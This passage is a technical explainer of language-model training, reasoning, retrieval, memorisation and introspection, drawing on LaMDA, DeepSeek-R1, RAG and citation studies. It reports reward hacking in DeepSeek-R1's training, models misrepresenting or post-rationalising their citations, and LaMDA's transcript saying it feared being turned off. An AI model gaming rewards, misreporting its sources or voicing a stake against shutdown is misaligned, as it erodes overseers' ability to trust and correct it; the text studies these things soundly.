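Suppose a user writes that they are going swimming in the sea tomorrow, and the safety threshold is 0.8. The candidates and numbers here are invented.

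| Candidate | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| "If a rip current catches you, swim parallel to the shore." | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 4.05 |
| "Go alone at midnight and you'll have the bay to yourself." | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 4.20 |

The third candidate has the highest score but fails the safety filter, so the user receives the second. Tripling the weight on sense protects against replies that are vivid but make no sense. A candidate rated 0.4 for sense and 0.9 on the other two would score 3.00, which is lower than the score for "That's nice." With equal weights, the candidate would score 2.20 and "That's nice" would score 1.20. Google chose the factor of three because it worked well in practice.

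Google also used the ratings to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, then fine-tuned LaMDA to produce replies like the 800,000 that scored highest. The next section describes a further stage, which let the model check its claims with a search system.

### What the ratings achieved

The labels came from crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks. To collect quality labels, workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues report 121,000 turns for these conversations in one place and 61,000 in another, perhaps because the lower figure counts only LaMDA's turns. Five other workers judged each reply, which counted as sensible if at least three said it was. For the safety labels, workers held 8,000 conversations with 48,000 turns, and in some conversations they deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. Together, the quality and safety data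 were less than 0.001% the size of the pretraining data.

| Share of replies rated | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, pretrained only | 76.6% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Sensible, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 88.0% | 92.3% |
| Safe, pretrained only | 84.8% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Safe, fine-tuned | 93.8% | 93.5% | 95.2% |

Making the pretrained model nearly 70 times larger raised its safety score by 3.2 points. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its score by 9 points, so it scored well above the largest model without fine-tuning. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected size to have little effect on safety. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, which contains both safe and unsafe remarks, so a larger model matches both more closely.

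A program that replies "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to anything else scores 70% for sensibleness, so LaMDA's 92.3% is less impressive than it looks. The rise in specificity from 49.8% to 79.0% is better evidence that the replies improved, since such a program would score almost nothing for specificity. The safety result is also limited, because the test conversations came from the same collection as the training ones. The workers who tried to provoke LaMDA mostly found common problems, so the test could hardly measure rare ones.

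### From choosing replies to training on preferences

Sample-and-rank takes a lot of computation to run, since LaMDA wrote and discarded 15 replies for each one it sent. Preference training, the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT, moves most of that computation into training. Reinforcement learning against a reward model adjusts the language model until it tends to write highly rated replies on the first attempt. Ouyang and colleagues left GPT-3's architecture unchanged, so GPT-3 and InstructGPT behave differently only because their parameter values differ.

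Human preferences are a poor guide when raters can't easily tell whether an answer is right, as in difficult mathematics. Progress there began with a change to the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models, including five sizes of LaMDA, eight worked examples with a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. A model replied 27 when the examples contained only answers. When they also included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

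The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered. In one variant, LaMDA and a larger Google model called PaLM wrote one dot for each character in the equation needed, then gave the answer. In another, they wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than answering directly, which suggests that the models had to write useful content before the answer, and that writing more tokens or bringing up the subject was not enough.

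When LaMDA answered school mathematics problems correctly, its written steps were usually sound. Of 50 correct answers, 48 had correct reasoning and two were right by coincidence. Of 50 wrong answers, 23 had only small errors in their reasoning and 27 had serious ones.

### Training on reasoning

Developers then trained models to write such steps without examples in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory did this with problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. A solution earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. The training program compared each solution with the others in its group:

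Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where rᵢ is the reward for solution i. It made solutions with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less so, with limits on how far the model could move in one update. Leaving the second reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, none differs from the mean, and the problem teaches the model nothing.

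LaMDA also wrote 16 candidates, but it threw 15 away and its parameters stayed the same. Here all 16 change the parameters.

The first model trained in this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Taking a majority vote over many attempts at each problem raised its score to 86.7%. Its solutions grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model checked earlier steps more often, although nobody had supplied examples of such checking. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so faulty reasoning that reached the correct answer received the same reward as a valid proof.

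R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also brought back preference training, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. DeepSeek used these only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to *reward hacking*, where outputs earn high scores without being better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes the order of the stages to the fragility of new reasoning skills, which had to be well established before preference rewards could safely be added.

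### Why written steps add computation

At each layer, LaMDA can use results from earlier tokens, but only those computed in lower layers. So however long the text is, no calculation in a single run can pass through more than the model's 64 layers in sequence. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the choice of token depends on the top layer's output and the token then enters the next run at the bottom layer. A calculation spread over ten written tokens can therefore pass through ten times as many layers. The row of dots could not help in this way, because a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out.

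Five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and are rearranged by a long list of swaps. Swapping the first and third cups gives C B A D E, and then swapping the second and third gives C A B D E. Someone who writes down each new order needs only the last line and the next swap to continue, a shortcut that isn't available to someone who must read ten thousand swaps and then announce the final order at once.

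Computer scientists have made this precise for transformers with a fixed number of layers. If such a network answers immediately, and its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. Adding up numbers and checking whether a total is even are in TC⁰. The cup problem and the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network are probably not in TC⁰, but both claims rest on unproved conjectures. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question whether TC⁰ contains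 every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Written steps enlarge the class, and the number of steps matters. For an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
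| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

For a million tokens, log n is about 20, so a few remarks before the answer add almost nothing in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the results in the rows for linear and polynomial numbers of steps by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one action of the machine. To find the symbol under the head, the network adds up all earlier movements to get the head's current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. The proof uses an idealised attention that gives all its weight to the best-matching tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 result that extends the last row to the ordinary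 softmax.

Turing machines are slow because the head has to travel along the tape to reach anything stored there. A transformer that imitates one could need to write about t² tokens to run a program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows how a transformer can imitate the ordinary computer directly, using about t × (log t)² tokens. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. One of the paper's constructions adds a recurrent layer to the transformer, much as the hybrid designs with linear attention do.

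Experiments agree with the theory on small tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on problems that included combining permutations (the cup problem) and repeated squaring (*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, 2024). A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps they needed a great many layers or failed altogether. A shallow network could do addition with remainders, which is easy to do in parallel, without written steps.

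### Limits of the theorems

These theorems concern inputs of any length, but real inputs are finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how large a problem a fixed number of layers can solve without written steps. With 32 layers, a transformer can decide whether two points are connected in any network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limit is 2.1 billion points. Interpolating gives about 8 million for a model with LaMDA's 64 layers. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so adding layers is a more efficient way to solve such problems than writing more steps. But a developer fixes the number of layers before training, whereas a model can write more tokens for a harder question.

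Written steps have limits too. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) establishes the minimum number of steps needed to multiply, find a median and solve two other basic problems, again with idealised attention. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that no chain of polynomial length can be enough for NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems, unless P = NP. An ordinary computer can run a transformer, so a chain that short would give a fast algorithm for problems thought to have none.

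A proof that a transformer can solve a problem establishes only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments in which leading models were almost perfect at finding connections in small networks, and others in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the networks grew. In principle, 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points, but a particular 32-layer model may use the method in the proof, some other method or a rule of thumb, depending on the parameters it learned in training.

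## How a model looks information up outside itself

Written reasoning lets a model compute more, but it adds no new facts. A model that finished training in 2021 cannot work out the result of a match played in 2022, however many tokens it writes. "Retrieval" can mean either that a model recalls a fact from its parameters, which a later section covers, or that a program fetches text from elsewhere and adds it to the model's input. Only fetching can supply facts newer than the training data, and attention can draw on the fetched words as it does on any others.

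### LaMDA's toolset

Thoppilan and colleagues wanted to stop LaMDA from making statements that sounded plausible but contradicted known sources. A larger model could memorise more facts, but some facts change. One of their examples is the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, which goes up every year while the model's parameters stay the same.

LaMDA can use a toolset made up of a calculator, a translator and a search system. The toolset takes one string of text, tries it on all three tools and returns a list of their results. The string "135+7721" gives "7856" and "hello in French" gives "Bonjour". A tool that cannot parse the string adds nothing to the list. The search system can return short facts or snippets of web pages with their addresses.

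LaMDA can only produce text, so it cannot run a tool itself. Fine-tuning taught it to begin certain outputs with the name of a recipient, either "TS" for the toolset or "User" for the person. An ordinary program reads that first word and sends the rest to that recipient.

Suppose someone asks about Nadal's age. LaMDA first drafts a reply, "He is 31 years old right now", which the user does not see. Given the conversation and the draft, it then writes a query, "TS, Rafael Nadal's age". The toolset (TS) returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35", and the program adds this to the model's input. LaMDA now writes "User, He is 35 years old right now", and the program sends the user everything after the first word. LaMDA could instead have written another query, such as one about Nadal's favourite song. The loop continues until an output begins with "User". The operator limits the number of queries to prevent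 an endless loop, and the limit was four in the published example.

That example is a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that this is very unlikely, because Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s and they date the end of Miró's active years to the late 1960s. LaMDA sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and received a snippet from an Australian gallery's website about her late start as an artist. It sent the same query again and received the next result, which said that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The final reply mentioned the flower arranging, with a link, and left out Miró, though LaMDA had found nothing that either supported or refuted the claim about him.

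### Training data and results

Crowdworkers made the training examples by doing the research themselves. They talked to LaMDA or read earlier conversations, and looked for statements that needed checking. They did not check common knowledge or anything LaMDA said about its invented persona, such as "I baked three cakes last week". For other claims, they typed queries into the same toolset, rewrote LaMDA's reply to fit what they found, and added the addresses of any web pages they had used. LaMDA learned to write queries and revise drafts from the resulting 40,000 turns of dialogue. In another 9,000 turns, workers marked LaMDA's own queries and revisions as correct or incorrect.

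The main measure was *groundedness*:

groundedness = responses whose claims about the world known sources can support / all responses that make such claims.

A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no claim about the world, so it doesn't affect this score. LaMDA scored 73.2% on a test of 784 dialogue turns, far below crowdworkers who could use the search tools. But it beat crowdworkers without those tools on a related measure, the share of all replies that gave supportable information.

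Thoppilan and colleagues also report 65% "citation accuracy", a misleading name for the share of responses that gave a web address when their claims called for one, whether or not the page supported the claim. LaMDA could give a link and still be wrong. When a user asked how many apples remain from 184,624 after giving away 18,371, it answered 6 and linked to a homework website. LaMDA had access to a calculator that would have returned 166,253, but did not send it the subtraction.

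### Retrieval by vector similarity

LaMDA wrote its queries in words and sent them to an existing search system. Another method searches by comparing vectors. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach its usual name, often shortened to RAG. Earlier systems had combined a language model with a trained retriever, but mainly to copy answers from a passage. Lewis and colleagues used the passages to help a model write free-form text.

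They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A network based on BERT turned each passage into a vector d, and a program stored the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a vector q. The score of a passage is the inner product q·d, and softmax converts the scores into weights:

p(passage | question) = exp(q·d) / Σ exp(q·d′), with the sum over all passages d′.

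Suppose the question "How high is the Eiffel Tower?" has the vector (2, 1). The vectors here are invented, and real ones have hundreds of entries.

| Passage | Vector | Inner product | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Paris landmark is 330 metres tall." | (1.5, 1) | 2×1.5 + 1×1 = 4 | 54.60 | 0.786 |
| "Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair." | (1.5, −0.5) | 2×1.5 − 1×0.5 = 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.175 |
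| "The Burj Khalifa is 828 metres tall." | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.039 |

The best passage contains neither "high" nor "Eiffel", so a search that counted shared words would probably have missed it. This search compared vectors, and training had given the vector for a question a large inner product with the vectors for passages that answer it. An attention head compares queries and keys in much the same way, but this comparison takes place outside the language model, between the question and whole passages, and only the few highest-scoring passages are kept.

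If the system keeps the best two passages, their weights become 0.818 and 0.182. The generator, a 400-million-parameter transformer called BART, then reads the question joined to each passage in turn. If it gives "330 metres" a probability of 0.9 with the landmark passage and 0.1 with the World's Fair passage, the answer's overall probability is 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.75. Later systems usually put all the chosen passages into a single prompt, and the model combines them through attention.

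RAG answered 44.5% of a set of real search questions correctly, compared with 36.6% for the best comparable model without retrieval, which had 11 billion parameters. Replacing the vector comparison with a standard word-overlap search lowered accuracy on these questions by about 12 points, but word overlap worked better for checking factual claims, which tend to contain distinctive names.

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the index. They asked the model who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using an index from one date or the other. The model's parameters stayed the same.

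| | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

Since only the index changed, the fetched text must have caused most of the difference. But the parameters contribute too. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a search question, RAG still got 11.8% right. In a task about Ernest Hemingway, the model relied on a particular passage to begin the title "The Sun Also Rises" but could finish it without one. BART on its own also completed the title when given "The Sun". A single phrase can therefore come partly from a document and partly from the parameters.

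### Searching over many steps

In a current search assistant, an ordinary program, which van Duijn and colleagues call the *harness*, still runs the tools and returns their results to the model. It also builds the prompts and repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. A current model can search before it writes any of its answer, whereas LaMDA wrote a draft first and then used the toolset to check it.

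Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied how GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three GPT-5.6 models, and several open models look information up. In their controlled tests, each model had one tool that returned search results with short snippets, another that opened a page, and a third that found text within the page. The model could search again, open a page or answer at any point.

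Researchers asked models about facts that had changed after their training. Search raised the models' accuracy by 27 to 42 points when they judged whether a claim was true. But in 53.6% of the cases where Luna used its normal web search, it answered from the snippets without opening a page. In August 2026, for example, the researchers asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, received 18 results, and confirmed the claim without opening any of them, citing PayPal's own site.

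Across the controlled tests, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the questions. In a more direct test on 50 claims about sport, the open model gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page, and never when the page was already in its prompt. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, accepted 16 outdated claims when it had to find the page, and still accepted 8 of 49 when the page was in its prompt.

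Walters and colleagues examined qwen3-8b's internal scores for footballers who had changed clubs, using methods explained in the section on internal states. In the failures, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page therefore influenced the computation but did not determine the answer. They did not change any activations, so the cause of the reversal is still unknown.

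Developers can also train a model to search. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes three open search agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent mixes searches with reasoning and earns a reward when its final answer is correct. This training is close to the method behind DeepSeek-R1 and has a similar gap, because the reward does not depend on whether the citations are right.

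### How often citations support their claims

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests by human raters. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, and the EBU (2025) attributed this largely to poor sourcing.

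Larger studies use another language model or a similar program to compare each claim with the page it cites. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested "deep research" agents, which write long reports from many web pages. Two studies examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and Iqbal, 2026) used trending searches, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covered medical information. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives results from DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark that also checked cited pages.

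| Test | Material checked | Share the cited source supported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports | 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
| Xu and Iqbal | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews | 89% |
| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 citations | 69% overall, 55% to 88% by model |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 leading commercial models | 39% to 77% by model |
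| *Does the Citation Matter?* | 12,175 cited statements in medical AI Overviews | 47% |

The two results for Google's AI Overviews, 89% and 47%, differ widely, so the measured accuracy of AI citations must depend heavily on the topic and the method of checking. Onweller and colleagues failed a claim if the source contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so they may have failed some sources for claims those sources were never meant to support. Walters and colleagues counted only contradictions and found them in 2.6% of Luna's answers under its normal search.

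Seo and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human judgments and found good agreement, but they could retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses. They also rated whether the type of source suited the question. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42% of its citations. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources in only 12% of its citations but chose unsuitable ones, often blogs, 30% of the time. Checking only whether the sources supported the claims would therefore have made Claude Haiku's citations look better than they were.

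A working link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. All 11 commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' test gave working links at least 94% of the time, and at least 80% of their citations were on the right topic. Allowing more searches did not help. Sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of 2 tool calls, 46% with a limit of 10 and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% at the lowest limit to 58% at the highest. Onweller and colleagues attribute this decline to information overload. Another possibility is that agents allowed to search more also make more claims, or more detailed ones, which are harder to support.

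Errors can also arise before a system writes its final report. Some deep research systems divide the work among several agents, so *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples sentences from each agent in three open-source systems to find where the errors start.

### Whether the source caused the answer

All these tests compare an answer with a source, so they can show that the two match but not that the model got its answer from the source. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Germany, the reader sees the same sentence and citation whether the model took "Berlin" from a retrieved page or recalled it from its parameters and then cited the page because it agreed.

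Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *faithful* only if the model had retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. They use the term *post-rationalisation* for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a matching source. They estimated that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were post-rationalised.

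Khan and Bhuyan repeated that experiment on a smaller model and added a control. Their model read five passages and correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight", citing an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

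This happened for 14% of statements on one set of Wikipedia questions, 15% on another and 9% on a third, but only 3% on questions about web pages. Without the added words, the model had never cited those passages for those statements. Reinforcement learning made little difference. Two of the three search agents moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

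The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine where a citation points. It is weaker evidence that the model answered from memory, because the Ledger article was in the prompt both times and could have been the source of the answer. The altered cartoon summary also contained part of the claim, so citing it was not wholly arbitrary. To find out whether the answer depended on the Ledger article, a researcher would have to remove the article, or change the name in it, and see whether the answer changed. Lewis and colleagues did something similar when they swapped indexes in their test on world leaders.

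## What outputs and models' own accounts reveal

When a model writes without searching, its answer can be compared only with its training text, because it retrieved no pages. Anyone who has some of that text can use the comparison to test what the model has stored. People can also ask the model about itself. Neither method requires looking at activations, so this evidence is the easiest to collect.

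### Text that comes back word for word

If a model can continue a novel exactly, page after page, its parameters must contain the novel in some form, because it has no other source. The standard test takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50, and measures the probability that it would write the other 50:

p = P(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉).

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. Because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this requires an average of about 87% per token. They tested 14 open models on 200 books, starting a new passage every ten characters. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised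 almost all of "1984" and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the opening few words of the Harry Potter novel, it wrote out nearly the whole book.

Short matches prove much less, because a model can produce a few words from a training document just by predicting well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and compared Wikipedia passages from that data with similar passages that were not in it. The model reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the others. So prediction alone would account for about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 / 7.54).

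The same comparison can reveal memorisation that the 0.1% threshold misses. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages from a comparable book outside its training data such low probabilities that, in one case, any probability above 10⁻²⁷ counted as evidence of memorisation. That threshold is an average of 29% per token, and nobody could sample enough replies to see a passage with that probability appear. A passage that fails the test may still be stored in the model, because this prompt may not bring it out.

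OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models and searches trillions of training tokens for the longest passages that match it word for word. It then shows the user the documents containing the most distinctive matches. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. A stock phrase, for example, may occur in thousands of documents. Barez and colleagues therefore treat this kind of matching separately from methods that estimate how much a training document influenced the model.

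### How much the parameters can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contained log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and each sequence contained 704 bits. No pattern could help a model predict the next token, so any improvement over guessing had to come from memory.

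After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down each sequence x with the model's help. This is −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives the sequence. For N sequences,

bits memorised = 704 × N − Σ (−log₂ p(xᵢ)).

If a model gives each correct token a probability of ½, each token takes 1 bit to encode instead of 11. The model has then memorised 10 bits per token, or 640 bits per 64-token sequence.

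Morris and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences. The total amount a model memorised rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters never memorised more than about 25 million bits. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

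At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of LaMDA's size could hold

137 billion × 3.6 = 493 billion bits, or about 62 gigabytes.

LaMDA was trained on 168 billion tokens, which leaves 2.9 bits of capacity per token. Storing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits without compression, so LaMDA could not contain a plain copy of its training text. A copy compressed sixfold would fit, but it would use about 85% of the capacity. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, gives 0.17 bits per token, far too few for even a well-compressed copy.

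These totals are extrapolations, since LaMDA is nearly 7,000 times larger than the largest model in the random-text experiment. Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, which would give LaMDA 34 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for its own small transformers trained on random data, which would give 13 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues regard their own figure as a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters.

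### Facts that work in one direction

Outputs can also provide clues about how a model stores what it has learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Some sentences put the description before the name, as in "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne". For these facts, the model gave the correct name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the correct description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name.

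GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but for the pairs it got right, it could name the parent's celebrity child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. Models could reverse a fact when the original sentence was in the prompt, so the difficulty was in recalling the fact, not in the logic.

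These results rule out the idea that a model stores facts like database entries, which a program can look up from either end. Later work suggests that the main cause is the order in which models predict text. Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on reversed text as well as ordinary text largely removed the problem. In 2025, Nie and colleagues used lines of Chinese poetry to test LLaDA, a diffusion model that does not write from left to right. LLaDA supplied the previous line nearly as often as the next one, whereas GPT-4o supplied the next line about 83% of the time and the previous one about 34%.

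### The LaMDA transcript

In June 2022, the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA for hateful language, believed it might be sentient. Lemoine had sent colleagues a transcript compiled from several conversations, which he later published. In it, he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. LaMDA replied, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." It also wrote that it feared being turned off and that this would be like death.

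The material also suggested that LaMDA had feelings and a soul. Shardlow and Przybyła point out that these claims appeared mostly as questions, as possibilities or in LaMDA's own replies, rather than as direct assertions by Lemoine. When people asked for his reasons, Lemoine said that no scientific framework existed for deciding the matter, that Google would not let anyone build one, and that his opinions were based on his religious beliefs.

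Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. Its spokesperson Brian Gabriel said such systems imitate exchanges found in millions of sentences and can write about any fantastical topic, including what it is like to be an ice cream dinosaur. Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

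Gabriel's remark contains the main objection, which applies to any statement a model makes about its inner life. People write constantly about their feelings and their fear of death, and novelists have written many such speeches for robots. A model trained to continue human text will produce similar statements whether or not it feels anything. In terms of probability,

odds of sentience afterwards = odds before × P(statement | sentient) / P(statement | not sentient).

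If the statement is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

LaMDA's fine-tuning did not make its self-descriptions more reliable, because the workers who checked its claims skipped those about its invented persona. In the same transcript, LaMDA wrote that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, which it did not have. A model's denial that it has feelings is no better as evidence if its developer trained it to write that.

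Shardlow and Przybyła go further and argue that a model like LaMDA cannot be conscious. They apply a theory of consciousness called integrated information theory to its architecture, so their argument depends on that theory being correct.

### Asking about a state the experimenter created

Nobody could check LaMDA's statements against the inner states they were meant to describe. In October 2025, Anthropic published experiments that avoided this problem by creating a state in a model and then asking the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method, called concept injection.

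To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words. During a new conversation, a program added the result, v, to the residual stream at one layer:

h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The text never mentioned bread, so naming it more often than by luck required some influence from the altered activations.

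A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection and named the concept, with the claim coming before the concept's name. The order mattered because adding the "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", and the model could then notice the odd word in its own text. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the reply denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

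The vectors might have made the model more likely to say yes, so Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The number of yes answers did not rise. Random vectors led to claims of detection in only 9 of 100 trials, even when the vectors were much stronger.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as Claude's reply, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to the activations for the text before the reply, Claude said this less often and sometimes made up a reason for the word. Adding the vector after the reply had no such effect, so Claude's answer depended partly on activations from before the word appeared, not just on the text.

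Lindsey can verify only two parts of a successful reply, that Claude detected an injected thought and that it named the right concept. Claude also described some injected thoughts as feeling intense or out of place, but it may have made up these details.

### Replications and criticism

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%, and neither reported one in the few dozen trials where nothing was injected. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" in 75% of cases, whatever the injected concept was. The injection made "yes" more likely, but the signal behind that answer seems to have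 carried little information about the concept.

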